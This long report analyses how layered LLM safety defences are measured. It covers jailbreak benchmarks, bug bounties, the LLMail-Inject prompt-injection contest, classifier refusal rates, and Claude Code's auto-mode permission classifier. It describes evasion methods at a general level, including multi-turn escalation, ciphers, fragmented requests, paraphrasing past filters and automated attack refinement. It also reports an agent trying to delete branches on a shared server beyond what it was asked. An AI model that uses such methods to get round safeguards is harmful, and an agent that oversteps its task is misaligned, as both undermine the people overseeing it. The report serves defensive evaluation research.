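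Removing layers one at a time can show whether each is needed. Against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt, ChannelGuard reduced attack success from 80% to 3% on the open model Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. Removing the filter on user prompts raised the rates back to 73% and 77%, while removing any other single filter did not change either model's rate. This is good evidence about prompt attacks, but the team did not repeat the removals for attacks through tools or memory. Each condition also had only 30 cases. On GPT-5, the complete defence let through five of 30 prompt attacks in the main comparison and two of 30 in the removal experiment.

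Layer comparisons can also mislead researchers about which mechanism stopped an attack. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) used an automated scanner with 17 attack probes to test four small programs that imitate LLM services. One had no defences, one had only a filter for suspicious phrases, one had only usage limits, and one combined all of these with further controls. The scanner recorded 40 vulnerabilities in the undefended program, 25 with the phrase filter, six with the usage limits and none with all the defences combined. The usage limits seemed to stop every jailbreak, although they do not examine what a prompt means, because the scanner sent requests too fast and the program rejected any beyond five per second.

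Maiorano saw the same distortion in a test with a larger set of attacks. The program with usage limits blocked nearly all of them when requests arrived at full speed, but none when Maiorano slowed the requests down.

Maiorano then put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of controls. This setup blocked the same share of attacks as the phrase filter alone. Measuring the model's own contribution would have required running it without the filters in front, but Maiorano judged that disabling production filters on a real Gemini service would take more engineering than such a small test justified. The test also counted a block only if the reply contained a fixed refusal phrase or an error code, so it would have missed a refusal in Gemini's own words. The matching rates are therefore poor evidence that the model's training added nothing.

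The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on what the system does with the requests that layer would have judged. The layer looks vital if the system lets them through, but may look almost useless if the system blocks them by default. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this effect in BARBICAN, a defence against prompt injection from their own research group, using 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Switching off one stage, a classifier that judges only borderline requests, changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined "off".

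They then kept the stage running but replaced its verdict with a constant. This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, all about attacks. BARBICAN blocks unresolved borderline requests by default, and that rule accounted for more of the stage's apparent catches than the classifier did. Substituting a much stronger classifier barely changed the system's output. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 published layered defences. Sixteen, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, measured contributions by removing or isolating components, but only one clearly stated what happened to a removed layer's traffic. Published claims about the value of single layers therefore deserve some caution, even when the experiments behind them look sound.

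Researchers can also test simpler safeguards by replacing them with a neutral substitute. One AI agent attaches a warning label to messages from other agents. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), rewording that label neutrally raised attack success from 0% to 60%. The researchers chose a combination of attack and model on which agents differed sharply, to make the effect easy to see, so an increase this large may not be typical.

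### How the test shapes the score

Even a test of one layer can give very different results depending on what the attacker is allowed to do. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal, reframe the request or escalate gradually. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks.

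| Model | Success in one turn | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro against single prompts but was the most resistant of all 15 models in conversation. Changing whether Grok reasons before it answers shifted its conversational rate by 45 percentage points. A laboratory that tests a different configuration from the one customers use could therefore badly misjudge the product.

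Conley and Chang warn against reading their figures as real-world failure rates. They deliberately included difficult prompts, did not re-check the original evaluation's outcome labels, and tested the models without the filters and instructions that products add. They also describe the study as comparative, not causal. The two tests seem to have used different requests, so the gap between them may not come entirely from the extra turns. Still, the reversal is large enough to make a single-prompt score a poor predictor of how a model will handle a persistent attacker.

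The number of attempts matters even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at 2%, this is about 10% after five attempts and 80% after 80. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the early open model Vicuna. It complied with 58% of them within five attempts and 98% within 80. GPT-4o complied with 7% within five attempts and 11% within 80. The much smaller increase for GPT-4o suggests that its refusals were not independent from one attempt to the next.

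Some studies average success rates over attempts, while others count a request as successful if any attempt works. Luo and Han therefore gave competing attacks of the same type equal query budgets before comparing 15 defences and their combinations. They found no single best defence, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of answer quality. They ran the main comparison on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because those models were easy to jailbreak, which left room for defences to improve safety. Each attack was a single prompt, so the recommended combinations may not work as well in conversations like those Cisco tested.

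Large studies usually use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), these automated graders often overcount successes because they can count harmful text as real help even when it does not answer the question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) concludes that the choice of grader affects both how strong an attack looks and how much a defence seems to help. Attackers can also exploit graders. Some outside testers of Anthropic's classifiers obtained very long answers that scored points through sheer length.

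The grader's instructions also matter. In the ChannelGuard study, agreement between two AI graders on GPT-5's outputs was 0.90 with one rubric and 0.06 with a vaguer one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A grader that makes the same mistakes on every system may still rank the systems correctly, but the absolute success rates it produces would be unreliable.

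### From the laboratory to production

The most common attack set is a fixed list of prompts, often from public collections that developers may have used for training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models, which are classifiers meant to screen prompts for a separate LLM. The test contained 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections to 33.8% on the 145 new ones, many of which put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting.

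Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but cannot prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder, since their author wrote them in styles that seemed likely to work.

The comparison also exaggerates the drop for some models. Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, so a guardrail that approves almost everything will score worse on the new set even if it is just as good at recognising attacks. The overall score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate fell little, if at all. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall sharply, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

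Young also found that two guardrails answered the prompt, instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. A test of one layer cannot fully assess this failure because the effect depends on what the rest of the system does when it receives an unreadable verdict.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) was more encouraging, finding that filters could reliably detect most of the jailbreaks tested. This is compatible with the earlier result if filters handle established attacks well but unfamiliar ones badly. Real attackers can switch to unfamiliar attacks as soon as a filter stops the established ones.

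Rewording is the simplest way to do so. In the ChannelGuard tests, attacks that avoided the listed phrases succeeded 57% to 67% of the time with the defence in place, almost exactly as often as without it. In Maiorano's test, the phrase filter blocked 10% of 60 original attacks and 2% of 300 paraphrases. These results are better evidence about phrase matching than about layered systems in general. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues tested an LLM-based classifier for comparison, and it stopped every reworded attack on the two open models, although 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. A batch of paraphrases is also a mild form of adaptation. An attacker who can see which attempts fail, and has a reason to continue, may do considerably better.

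Outside researchers often cannot inspect or switch off the safety layers in commercial systems. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues could see when Azure's filter intervened but could not adjust it. Independent researchers therefore tend to test either open components, which may differ from those in commercial products, or a commercial service whose safeguards are unknown. Providers can run the experiments that outsiders cannot, or give outsiders access to versions with different layers removed, as Anthropic did with government testers.

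Attacks also make up a far larger share of laboratory sets than of live traffic. In Young's test, 65% of the prompts were harmful. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of those and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones, so about 94% of its flags were correct. In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among 10 million daily conversations, the same error rates would produce 82 correct flags and about 880,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 10,700 would be correct. The published 82.0% detection rate would no longer apply at a threshold strict enough for live traffic.

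The mix of attacks and harmless prompts can also distort how useful a later layer appears. In a simulation with public classifiers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the same pattern as in BARBICAN whenever the earlier layers passed on almost nothing but attacks. In production, most of what a later layer receives would probably be harmless conversations that an earlier layer flagged by mistake, and a benchmark in which half the prompts are attacks hardly tests whether the later layer can clear them.

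In laboratory tests, a defence's failure is stronger evidence than its success. If an attack defeats an exact copy of the deployed system, that system has a real weakness, even if no customer has yet tried the attack. Stopping a fixed list of attacks shows only that the defence works against those attacks, and how far to trust it against others depends on how varied and unfamiliar the tested ones were.

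The main argument for laboratory work is that only a controlled experiment can establish which layer caused a result. If successful attacks fall after a provider adds a classifier, the classifier may have stopped them, but attackers may also have moved to another service, or the provider may have updated the model in the same week. A staggered rollout could separate these explanations, but only if the provider could count the attacks that nobody caught. In a laboratory, researchers can hold everything else fixed and repeat the attack. Production logs from Maiorano's stand-in program would have shown usage limits stopping one jailbreak after another. A controlled change in the speed of the requests was needed to show that the limits offered no protection against a patient attacker.

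## Bug bounties and red-team challenges

A fixed list of test prompts can't reproduce a patient attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. Companies therefore also ask people to attack their systems. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report ways past a company's safeguards. In a red-team challenge, the company invites many people to try during a set period. These programmes come closer to production than a benchmark does because the attackers can adapt. But the participants have permission to attack, the company chooses their questions, and they want a prize rather than the forbidden answer.

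### The challenges of early 2025

Anthropic reported two such studies in early 2025. For the first, it invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic estimates that they spent 3,000 hours or more, an average of only seven or eight hours per person invited. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

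The second study was a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, against a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with a rubric listing the details a useful answer would contain, and gave participants feedback.

Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them answered all eight. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a summary by HackerOne, the bug bounty company that helped run the challenge, instead gives 339 as the number of participants, with more than 300,000 chats between them. If Anthropic's description is right, an unknown number of other people never passed the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was below 1.2% (four out of 339).

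Four teams shared $55,000 in prizes. HackerOne credits one with a universal jailbreak and another with a "borderline-universal" one, while the other two needed several jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic estimates that the four successful attackers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still took at least three hours to get the eighth. The first study is therefore less reassuring, since few of its participants can have worked for close to 50 hours. The average is also a poor guide to how long a typical skilled attacker would need, because it excludes everyone who would have succeeded only after the challenge closed.

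The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader for the sixth question, and someone trying to build a weapon has no grader to identify which details are still missing.

Anthropic also compared the quality of answers from successful jailbreaks with those from a model without safeguards. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbreaks scored 4.8 rubric points and the model without safeguards scored 7.0. The company took this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable, but acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The scores fit the second explanation well, since the average jailbreak scored within one point of the pass mark on seven of the eight questions and outscored the model without safeguards on one. The contest therefore gives little idea of how good the answers could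 have become if participants had kept going.

The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 were smaller and had a lower false positive target than the ones in these studies, so Anthropic could not assume they were as robust. It therefore replayed successful attacks from its outside testing programme. The system that had withstood the 3,000 hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the candidate for release blocked 98.3%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attackers had never seen the new system and so could not adapt to it. Anthropic also noted that few providers guarded their models with classifiers at the time, so attackers had little practice at getting past classifiers.

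### A standing bounty

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a programme for selected researchers that ran until May 18, 2025. A permanent programme followed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how it worked in February 2026. Accepted participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to the model through an alias, a separate name that lets the company monitor their attempts and train on them. Their jailbreaks may target only eight set questions about biology. An automated system judges how informative each answer is, and payment rises with how widely the jailbreak works, up to $45,000 for a new universal one. The programme's rules page, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, gave a maximum of $35,000 in May 2026. An average of more than 100 people a month had been active since May 2025.

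This design fixes the main weakness of the public challenge. The alias runs the company's most advanced live model with the same classifiers, so participants attack the system customers use. Before significantly changing the classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty on the new version.

The bounty still leaves out part of the layered system. Participants have approved accounts, so they skip sign-up checks, and nobody bans them for attacking. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to include offline monitoring by running its monitoring classifiers on the bounty traffic to see how well they identified people who had bypassed the live defences, which would have resembled a test with planted attacks. But by February 2026 Anthropic had deprioritised offline monitoring in this area because it had not found the results actionable enough. Its description of the bounty gives no figure for how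 many bypasses the monitors caught.

How much a lack of reports shows about a system's security depends partly on the size of the bounty. In 2025 the top payment was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours. At $45,000, the rate is $900 an hour. But these rates assume the attacker is sure to win the top prize. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected pay falls to $90 an hour, and a skilled security researcher may have better uses for the time. Anthropic recognised the problem and said it would track the number of active participants and look for black markets where a jailbreak might fetch more.

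Participants may not reveal the questions or details of the classifiers, and they need permission to publish their jailbreaks, even after Anthropic has fixed them. These rules keep effective attacks away from people who might use them, but also prevent outside researchers from counting the discoveries or judging how serious they were. The public version of the February report says that the bounty found jailbreaks, but not how many.

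### How rare are public universal jailbreaks?

In this area, Anthropic worries most about a non-expert who finds a universal jailbreak through an ordinary web search and uses it for weeks to get help with a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic expected a highly effective jailbreak of this kind to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days.

That amounts to between 37 and 73 days a year. How many jailbreaks this allows depends on how quickly the company can fix them:

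share of days = (public jailbreaks per year × days until each is fixed) / 365.

If a fix takes ten days, the estimate allows for about four to seven public jailbreaks a year. If it takes 60 days, a single jailbreak is available for about a sixth of the year.

In 2025 Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within ten days, but thought that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. In an experiment that supported the faster estimate, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date into an older and a newer half. It then had language models write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on these variations. Attack success on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of legitimate advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one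 to two hours, though deploying it could add days.

By February 2026, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the previous May. Its contractors, who search forums and black markets, had found none in private spaces either, although the company admitted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. The bounty and other outside testing had found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but said they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks of its classifiers were rare.

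The conclusion seems reasonable, since Anthropic's contractors should be able to find any jailbreak that others can find with a web search. But the bounty makes the rarity of public jailbreaks weaker evidence that the classifiers are strong. The people most likely to discover a jailbreak have signed an agreement not to publish it and can earn thousands of dollars by reporting it. Even if jailbreaks were plentiful, a well-run bounty would have the benefit of keeping many of them out of public view.

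It also provides almost no information about attackers who find a jailbreak and keep it to themselves. Anthropic considered this less likely, partly because "even fairly extensive red-teaming" had uncovered only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model's answers worse. It added that many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one jailbreak might also block others that nobody had reported. The first part of that argument depends on how good the red-teamers were at finding the jailbreaks that existed.

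### Better searchers find more

Government testers had already shown that different people could find different flaws. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found more than one universal jailbreak while testing several versions of the company's classifiers before and after deployment. One jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the flaw. Other attacks hid forbidden content in ciphers or split it into harmless-looking fragments. The testers also built software that refined attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

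These teams had advantages that bounty participants lacked, including the classifiers' scores and documentation of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic sees the two groups as complementary because bounties produce many varied reports and specialists find subtler problems. The blogger thezvi (2026), reviewing the company's August 2026 assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from it that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are.

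The most direct comparison followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company built its own automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Both used the same eight questions against the same three generations of production classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

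The number of reports a bounty receives depends on how many weaknesses exist and how likely participants are to find each one. Suppose a system has five serious weaknesses. If participants have a 10% chance of finding each one, independently, the bounty will produce no reports 59% of the time. If the chance is 90%, that will happen only once in 100,000 times. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence of security only if participants were likely to find the weaknesses, so a company has to know how good they are at finding them before it can interpret the result.

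Anthropic's result suggests that the human searchers missed a lot. For 23 of the 24 pairs, a machine could find a better attack in two days than people had found in months of paid effort. This weakens the February argument that extensive red-teaming finds few universal jailbreaks, at least where the red-teaming was a bounty. The claim that public jailbreaks are rare is largely unaffected, because it rests on web searches, not the skill of bounty hunters.

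The result doesn't show how easily a criminal could do the same. In its announcement, Anthropic does not specify what access the system had to the classifiers or how much computing power it used, but promises a fuller account later. The 24 pairs are not independent trials, because they involve one automated system, eight questions and three related classifiers. The comparison concerns the best attack in each pair, so it doesn't count distinct weaknesses, although Anthropic judges the automated findings more substantial in aggregate.

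Such a count would make it possible to estimate the share of weaknesses that a bounty finds, and even a rough estimate would be more informative than the number of reports alone. Suppose the automated system found 20 distinct weaknesses and the bounty found five, including four that the system also found. The bounty would have found four of the system's 20, or 20%, and capture–recapture would put the total at 25, or more if people and machines tend to miss the same weaknesses.

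A provider can also use automated search to make the deployed system safer, by attacking each new classifier for two days before releasing it. Whether this gives defenders an advantage depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find, and slow fixes were what had disappointed Anthropic in the February assessment.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each one enables, and the launch of Claude Fable 5 showed how disruptive a disagreement about that harm can be. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't reliably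 check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The bypass was real, but Anthropic argued that it mattered little because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

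Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge such reports. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four points:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
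| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes straight to CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the provisional level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

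Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak no longer benefits an attacker.

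This scoring is a sensible way to decide which reports need an urgent response, but it can mislead as a measure of safeguards. A jailbreak that defeats every layer may get a low score if rival models offer the same help or if whoever found it has kept it secret. Scores could also fall from one year to the next without any improvement in the safeguards, so they can't replace a record of which layers failed. It would also help if outsiders assigned some of the scores, since a company under threat of export controls has an interest in low ones.

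Anthropic opened a reporting channel on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The model's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so researchers may report many bypasses that unlock only routine work. A rise in reports would mean little without knowing how severe the bypasses are.

### A contest with stacked defences

Companies usually disclose the successful attacks from their bug bounties but not the failed ones, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. A prompt injection contest organised by Microsoft and academic researchers was more open. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) publishes the attacks of the contest's 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

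The target was a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote an email that the assistant might read while helping its user, and tried to make the assistant send a message the user had not requested. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, escape detection, and trigger the email tool with the right recipient and content. Participants knew in general how the defences worked and received feedback on each stage, but could not see the assistant's reply.

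The organisers tested four defences, separately and together. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, is a classifier that examines the text of the email. TaskTracker checks for changes in the model's activations after it reads outside material. The fourth defence used another language model to judge whether the email contained an injection.

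Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded completely. But many participants kept trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. The middle column below shows this share for one of the four tasks, stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The numbers of attempts are averages over all four tasks and include only teams that succeeded.

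| Defence | Teams that got through | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | not reported |

Stacking the defences clearly helped, though one team in six still got through. When the organisers later replayed the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the judge caught 99.4% of them. Yet almost a third of the teams that tried to steal the figure had beaten the judge. Recall can be high despite frequent break-ins because it counts every attack equally, including thousands written for other defences, while a team that fails hundreds of times still gets through if one attack works.

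The replay also suggests that the layers do not fail independently. The text classifier missed 39.6% of these attacks, an early version of TaskTracker missed 23.9%, and the judge missed 0.6%. If their errors were independent, about 14 attacks would have got past all three. The published combined recall of 99.7% implies that roughly 75 did, about five times as many. The combination still missed fewer attacks than any single layer. The layers' errors probably overlap because some of the attacks read like ordinary office email, which makes them hard for any detector to recognise.

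Disguising the emails this way made them less likely to work. Emails that escaped detection triggered the tool 4% of the time, compared with about 19% for those the defences caught. Testing the detector alone would therefore exaggerate the danger of the attacks it missed, since many of them would have failed anyway.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences in response to the first phase and added a list that blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases. Nobody then beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the second phase used only the two simpler ways of retrieving emails and drew about a quarter as many submissions as the first. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which changes helped. The attackers improved too. The original text classifier caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase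 but only 43% of those from the second.

Old attacks written by people still sometimes worked against newer models. Attacks on Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks but 32% of the time with the contest prompts. For GPT-5, the success rate was at most 0.2% on earlier tests of AI agents and 23% with the contest prompts. GPT-5.4 also wrote 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that the participants had used. Without refinement, 18% of these worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

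The contest had no real users whose mail might be blocked by mistake. Abdelnabi and colleagues set each classifier to flag less than 5% of harmless texts in calibration, but they note that genuine emails are full of instructions, which text classifiers may confuse with attacks. At a company that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, a single classifier with a false positive rate just below 5% would raise almost 500 false alarms a day.

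## Measurements on live traffic

Live traffic includes the ordinary users whom a contest leaves out, so it is the natural place to measure how often a safeguard interrupts people by mistake. Missed attacks are much harder to count there because nobody knows which conversations contain them, so providers measure misses mostly on substitutes, such as red-teamers' attempts or synthetic examples. The published evidence for this comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may work differently.

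### What a refusal rate measures

Anthropic's first published classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to Sharma and colleagues. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that this increase and the 23% computational overhead had made the system less practical to deploy. They call the 0.38% a refusal rate, but it is the increase over the model's refusals without the classifiers.

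A provider can calculate a refusal rate without knowing whether any conversation was an attack. It counts the queries that the classifier blocked and divides by all queries. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

refusal rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

When attacks are rare, nearly all refusals are false positives. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier refuses 5,000 queries, or 0.05%. Between 4,900 and 5,000 of those refusals are mistakes, depending on how many attacks it catches. The false positive rate is therefore about 0.05%, but recall could be anything from zero to 100%.

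Live traffic also provides enough queries to measure low rates. By the rule of three, even if a tester sees no false alarms, it takes about 6,000 harmless queries to show that the false positive rate is below 0.05%. The service in the example receives that many in under a minute.

Synthetic tests are a weaker guide than measurements on live traffic. Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught almost 95% of the harmful conversations in a synthetic test and flagged no harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration drew up the warning signs during a year of red-teaming, and that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. By then, Anthropic had started running it on a limited amount of Claude traffic. Real students and engineers may phrase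 their questions in ways the synthetic prompts didn't include, so either error rate could be different on live traffic.

An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users. If 1% of queries concern advanced biology or chemistry and every refusal is for one of those, an overall rate of 0.05% means the classifier refuses 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

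Rates also depend on whether they are measured per query or per session. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reported that, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the company said its classifiers would send users to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. That limit is a hundred times 0.05%, but a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, a session of 100 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, and have a wider safety margin.

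*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a catch rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier. That rate covers only the technique behind the export controls, so Anthropic knew what to look for. The rate for techniques nobody has reported could be far lower.

A refusal rate describes only the traffic that reaches the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's traffic did not reach it.

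### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues designed the exchange classifier to catch answers disguised to look innocent without their prompts, and also forbidden requests that attackers had scattered in fragments through harmless text. The input classifier had missed these requests. The fragments often become recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and the exchange classifier is still checking at that point.

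These disguises usually make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could search for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The final system is the probe-based cascade that Anthropic ran in shadow deployment. When the probe escalates an exchange to the more compute-intensive classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The cascade uses 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of classifiers, so if that pair still added about 23% to the model's computation, the cascade adds less than 1%.

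| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | Serious jailbreaks found by red-teamers | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small language model | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Only the refusal rates come from real users. The final system refused 0.05% of production queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the first paper, a reduction of almost 90%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. It is also slightly higher than the rates for the two systems that came before it. Even these rates are not strictly comparable, because the systems protected different models at different times.

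The team also largely chose these rates. It set the thresholds of the two single-stage systems so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It calibrated the second stage of the first cascade in the same way. All three then refused less than 0.1% of Anthropic's own traffic. That result is useful, and only live traffic could have revealed it. But a provider could get almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little without a miss rate at the same threshold.

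The paper relies on red-teaming to measure misses. The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per query, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the system were as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers would expect to find 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the first cascade, they would find one or none 48% of the time. These calculations treat discoveries as independent and the earlier rates as exact, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is. The results favour the new system over the oldest one, but provide little evidence that it is stronger than the cascade it replaced.

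Some differences between the tests probably made the later systems look worse. Anthropic let the people attacking the two cascades practise on earlier questions and grading rubrics, and it raised the top reward to $35,000. It also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have made the later systems look either better or worse.

The results also depended on who was searching for jailbreaks. No bounty participant found one that got the first cascade to answer all eight questions about its forbidden subjects in nearly full detail. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

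### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has come closer to measuring real misses in Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Hostile users are not the main danger in this product. Claude Code originally asked for permission before most edits and commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which classifiers make these decisions.

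Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for agents that overstep while trying to help. In one incident, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches from a shared server. Anthropic expects the classifier to also stop harmful actions that result from prompt injection, but tuned it on overreach and honest mistakes, so the "real cases" in the evaluation are not attacks.

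Fixed rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later. Other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons in writing before it decides. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

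| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives | Anthropic counts the actions as harmless |
| 52 cases of overreach in employees' sessions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | Anthropic created them as dangerous actions |

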